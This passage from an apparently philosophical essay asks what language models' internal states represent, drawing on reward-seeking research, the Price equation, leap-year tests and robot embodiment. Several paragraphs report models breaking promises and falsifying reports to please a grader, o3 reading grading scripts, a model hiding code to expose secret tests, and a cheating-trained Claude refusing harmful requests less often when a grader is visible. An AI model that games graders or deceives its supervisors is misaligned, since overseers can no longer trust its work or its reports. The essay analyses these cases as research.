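The late model broke its promise nearly as often before reading any of the documents, so the large change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model could falsify reports. Two models trained to cheat on tests were also more sensitive to the grader's preferences than the original models. After this training, the average gap on one feature of coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

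### Motive and content

These results concern motive, meaning whose wishes a model acts on. They don't show that its states are about approval instead of the world, just as taking a bribe doesn't show that a referee can't see the ball go out. In one transcript, the late model planned to make the promise and then use the tool, and wrote, "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor." The experimenters chose which transcripts to quote, so this one may not be typical. The model's state for promises seems to have been accurate, but what it did about promises changed with the documents.

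The beliefs about the grader reveal more about content, because the model learned them from false documents. Two copies of one model behaved very differently because their beliefs about the grader differed. These states therefore appear able to misrepresent the grader and to affect behaviour when they do. The model acquired the beliefs by predicting text, and the grader never rewarded it in the way the documents described.

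This is awkward for the view that each new belief needs its own feedback. A defender of feedback can answer that real graders had already rewarded the model many times, which gave it a state about graders that the documents could build on. The late model's stronger response fits two explanations. Further rewards may have made that state's content more precise, or the content may have been there all along and come to influence the model's behaviour more.

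Evidence from inside a network could help decide between them. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, in which probes found different internal states for tasks that were easier and harder to cheat on, a difference that grew during training. Pushing the activations away from the direction that stood for the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward, so the model was using that state. But graders, tests, scores and chances to cheat tend to occur together in training, so researchers would have to vary them separately to find out which one the state tracks.

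### What varied training favours

Using an internal state in many different ways can narrow its content if one outside condition explains success in every use. But when a model learns many tasks from rewards, the grader's approval is always one such condition.

*Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model, suggests that this affects motives too. In the model, reward-seeking could start out very unlikely and still dominate after training if the tasks were varied enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) sets out a more general framework for measuring what makes some traits more common during training. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

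In 1,000 rounds of training on sorting lists, a sorting trick and a habit of working out what the grader checks each have 1,000 chances to earn a reward. If the rounds are spread evenly across 100 different tasks, the trick has only ten chances, but the habit still has 1,000. Careful reading and good arithmetic would benefit in the same way, so variety doesn't favour reward-seeking alone.

In CoinRun, moving the coin in a few levels taught agents to go for the coin and not the end of the level, because the two now led to different rewards. Similarly, adding a better-informed rater can separate truth from one rater's misconceptions. But varying the training can't separate doing a task well from satisfying whatever grader is in use, because no training task can reward a model for giving up reward. Variety therefore rules out only contents that belong to one task. If a state helps with both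 sorting and French, its content can't be "this list is sorted", but it could still be "the grader will accept this".

Training can also spread a state that is not itself rewarded. Suppose that a model solves 100 sums, 60 of them with tidy working, and gets 45 of the tidy ones and 15 of the others right. If the next round copies only the 60 right answers, the share with tidy working rises from 60% to 75%, even though the grader checks only the answers. The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, gives the same result. The covariance between tidiness and reward is 0.45 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.09, and dividing by the average reward of 0.6 gives a rise of 0.15.

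*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applied this equation to features inside a language model that was learning to solve maths problems and was rewarded only for right answers. The experimenters measured the features at the network's twelfth layer and let training change only later layers. The same text therefore always produced the same features, and a feature could become more common only if the model wrote different text. The equation described the changes accurately. Features with almost no initial correlation with reward stayed close to their original levels overall.

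This matters for the requirement that states have a history of selection. The fact that a state became more common during training doesn't alone show that training selected it for anything, or what for. As with the frog, one has to find out what caused the rewards.

### Code that runs

Some rewards don't depend on a person's opinion of an answer. NVIDIA's *Mastering Agentic Techniques*, a guide for developers, recommends human feedback for qualities that rules can't capture, and "verifiable rewards" where a program can check the result, such as an exact maths answer or code that passes its tests. A model that writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries again is in a feedback loop with a computer, and its code has effects there whether or not anyone approves of it.

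Tests can still leave several possibilities open. A model writing a program to identify leap years might use any of several rules that pass the same tests.

| Rule | 2023 | 2024 | 1900 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divisible by 4 | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Divisible by 4 but not by 100 | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Divisible by 4 but not by 100, unless also by 400 | Right | Right | Right | Right |

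Tests on 1900 and 2000 can distinguish the three rules, which all give the same answers for 2023 and 2024. A rater who thinks that every fourth year is a leap year would keep accepting the first rule, whereas a test for 1900 would catch the mistake. But the test's author had to supply the right answer for 1900, and if the author had shared the rater's belief, the test would have rewarded the same mistake. Opinion matters less for outcomes such as whether the program crashes or how long it takes to run.

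A language model's states about the code itself are probably the easiest to interpret. The computer executes the text that the model writes, so the text is closely connected to what it is about. If the model has a state with the content "this list is sorted" and the list is not sorted, the state is false of a real list in the computer's memory, and the mistake explains why the program then fails. A state about leap years is harder to interpret, because it could be about the calendar or only about the tests.

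Checkable rewards don't prevent models from aiming at the grader. According to Højmark and colleagues, some stages of o3 often searched for the grading script and read it. They also report that METR, an independent evaluator, found OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hiding code in its submissions that would reveal secret tests. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a reward model's score. Combining the two can narrow the range of behaviour that earns a high reward where they have different weaknesses. For instance, a program that only stores the test answers would pass the tests, but the reward model might give it a low score.

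Training on bad tests may leave the content of a model's internal states largely unchanged and affect its motives only in some settings. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how Qi and colleagues trained a version of Anthropic's Claude on the worst automatically graded tasks they could find. The model cheated readily on such tasks but was no worse than the ordinary version at refusing harmful requests, such as helping with a terrorist plot. It became worse at refusing when the experimenters told it that it would be graded and made a grader visible. The natural explanation is that the model recognised the plot in both settings and the grader changed how it responded.

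### A trained network in a new loop

Engineers can connect a language model to a humanoid robot, so that the text it writes becomes commands to the motors in the robot's joints. On Dennett's account, a thermostat moved from a room to a water tank comes to represent the tank. It is less clear whether connecting a language model to a robot changes what the model's internal state for knees, or for the number 0.4, represents.

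There is a good case that connecting a language model to a robot changes what the model's internal states mean. Suppose the model's output "0.4" went into a spreadsheet yesterday and goes to a motor in the robot's knee today. The same internal state now makes a leg bend. On Millikan's theory, a signal's meaning depends on what its consumer, the system that uses it, needs from it, and here the consumer has changed. If engineers keep the connection because the robot stays upright, the new use also begins to build up its own history of selection.

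What a system is attached to helps settle which particular thing its internal state is about, such as which cup is "the cup in front of me", just as identical thermostats in neighbouring houses each register the temperature of their own house.

One argument against the view that feedback gives these states their content is that a language model's state for knees is far less adaptable than a thermostat's. It is connected to states for legs, bending, stairs and falling over, and would be useless for running a boiler. If the model can control a body that is new to it, that is probably because those states already match how bodies work. A sceptic could reply that the states carried useful information all along but acquired content only when the robot began to use it. That would mean the knee state had no content when the model was explaining to someone how knees work, which is hard to believe.

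An experimenter could test this by secretly swapping two of the robot's labels, so that the command called "knee" moves the elbow. A capable model would send the command, see the wrong joint move and note that "knee" moves the elbow, after which it could control the robot correctly. The note is true only if "elbow" in it still means elbow, so the model would have adapted to the new loop by relying on what its states meant before.

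An experiment at MIT suggests that models can learn a good deal from the results of their actions. Heute's *KI-Agenten auf einsamer Insel ausgesetzt*, an Austrian newspaper report, describes 13 agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 that spent 30 hours on a simulated island without direction. Six discovered that they could throw things farther by letting go mid-jump. When the researchers later set tasks, such as getting as many objects as possible to the top of the highest peak, these agents clearly beat newcomers. They had learned facts about the island by acting there, but could describe those facts using the ideas of throwing and jumping they already had.

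If developers instead changed the network's weights by training it for long enough only on the robot with the swapped labels, the state that the word "knee" produces would come to guide the robot's elbows. Teleosemantic theories would then give that state a new content. If the developers also kept training the network on ordinary text, the state would have two conflicting functions, and the network would perform better with separate states for the robot's command and for knees.

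Robots may well get training that changes their weights. Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, expects them to learn first by large-scale imitation and then by reinforcement learning in simulation, much as language models do. Simulators are never exactly right. If a simulator's gravity is 10% too weak, training will favour internal states that suit weak gravity, and the robot will use too little force to lift a full pan in a real kitchen. Its state for the pan's weight is wrong if it represents what the real pan weighs, but right if it represents what such a pan would weigh in the simulator. The robot's past training supports the second interpretation, while its present connection to the real pan supports the first. If the robot keeps learning in the kitchen, its rewards will soon depend on real pans too, which will gradually weaken the case for the second interpretation.
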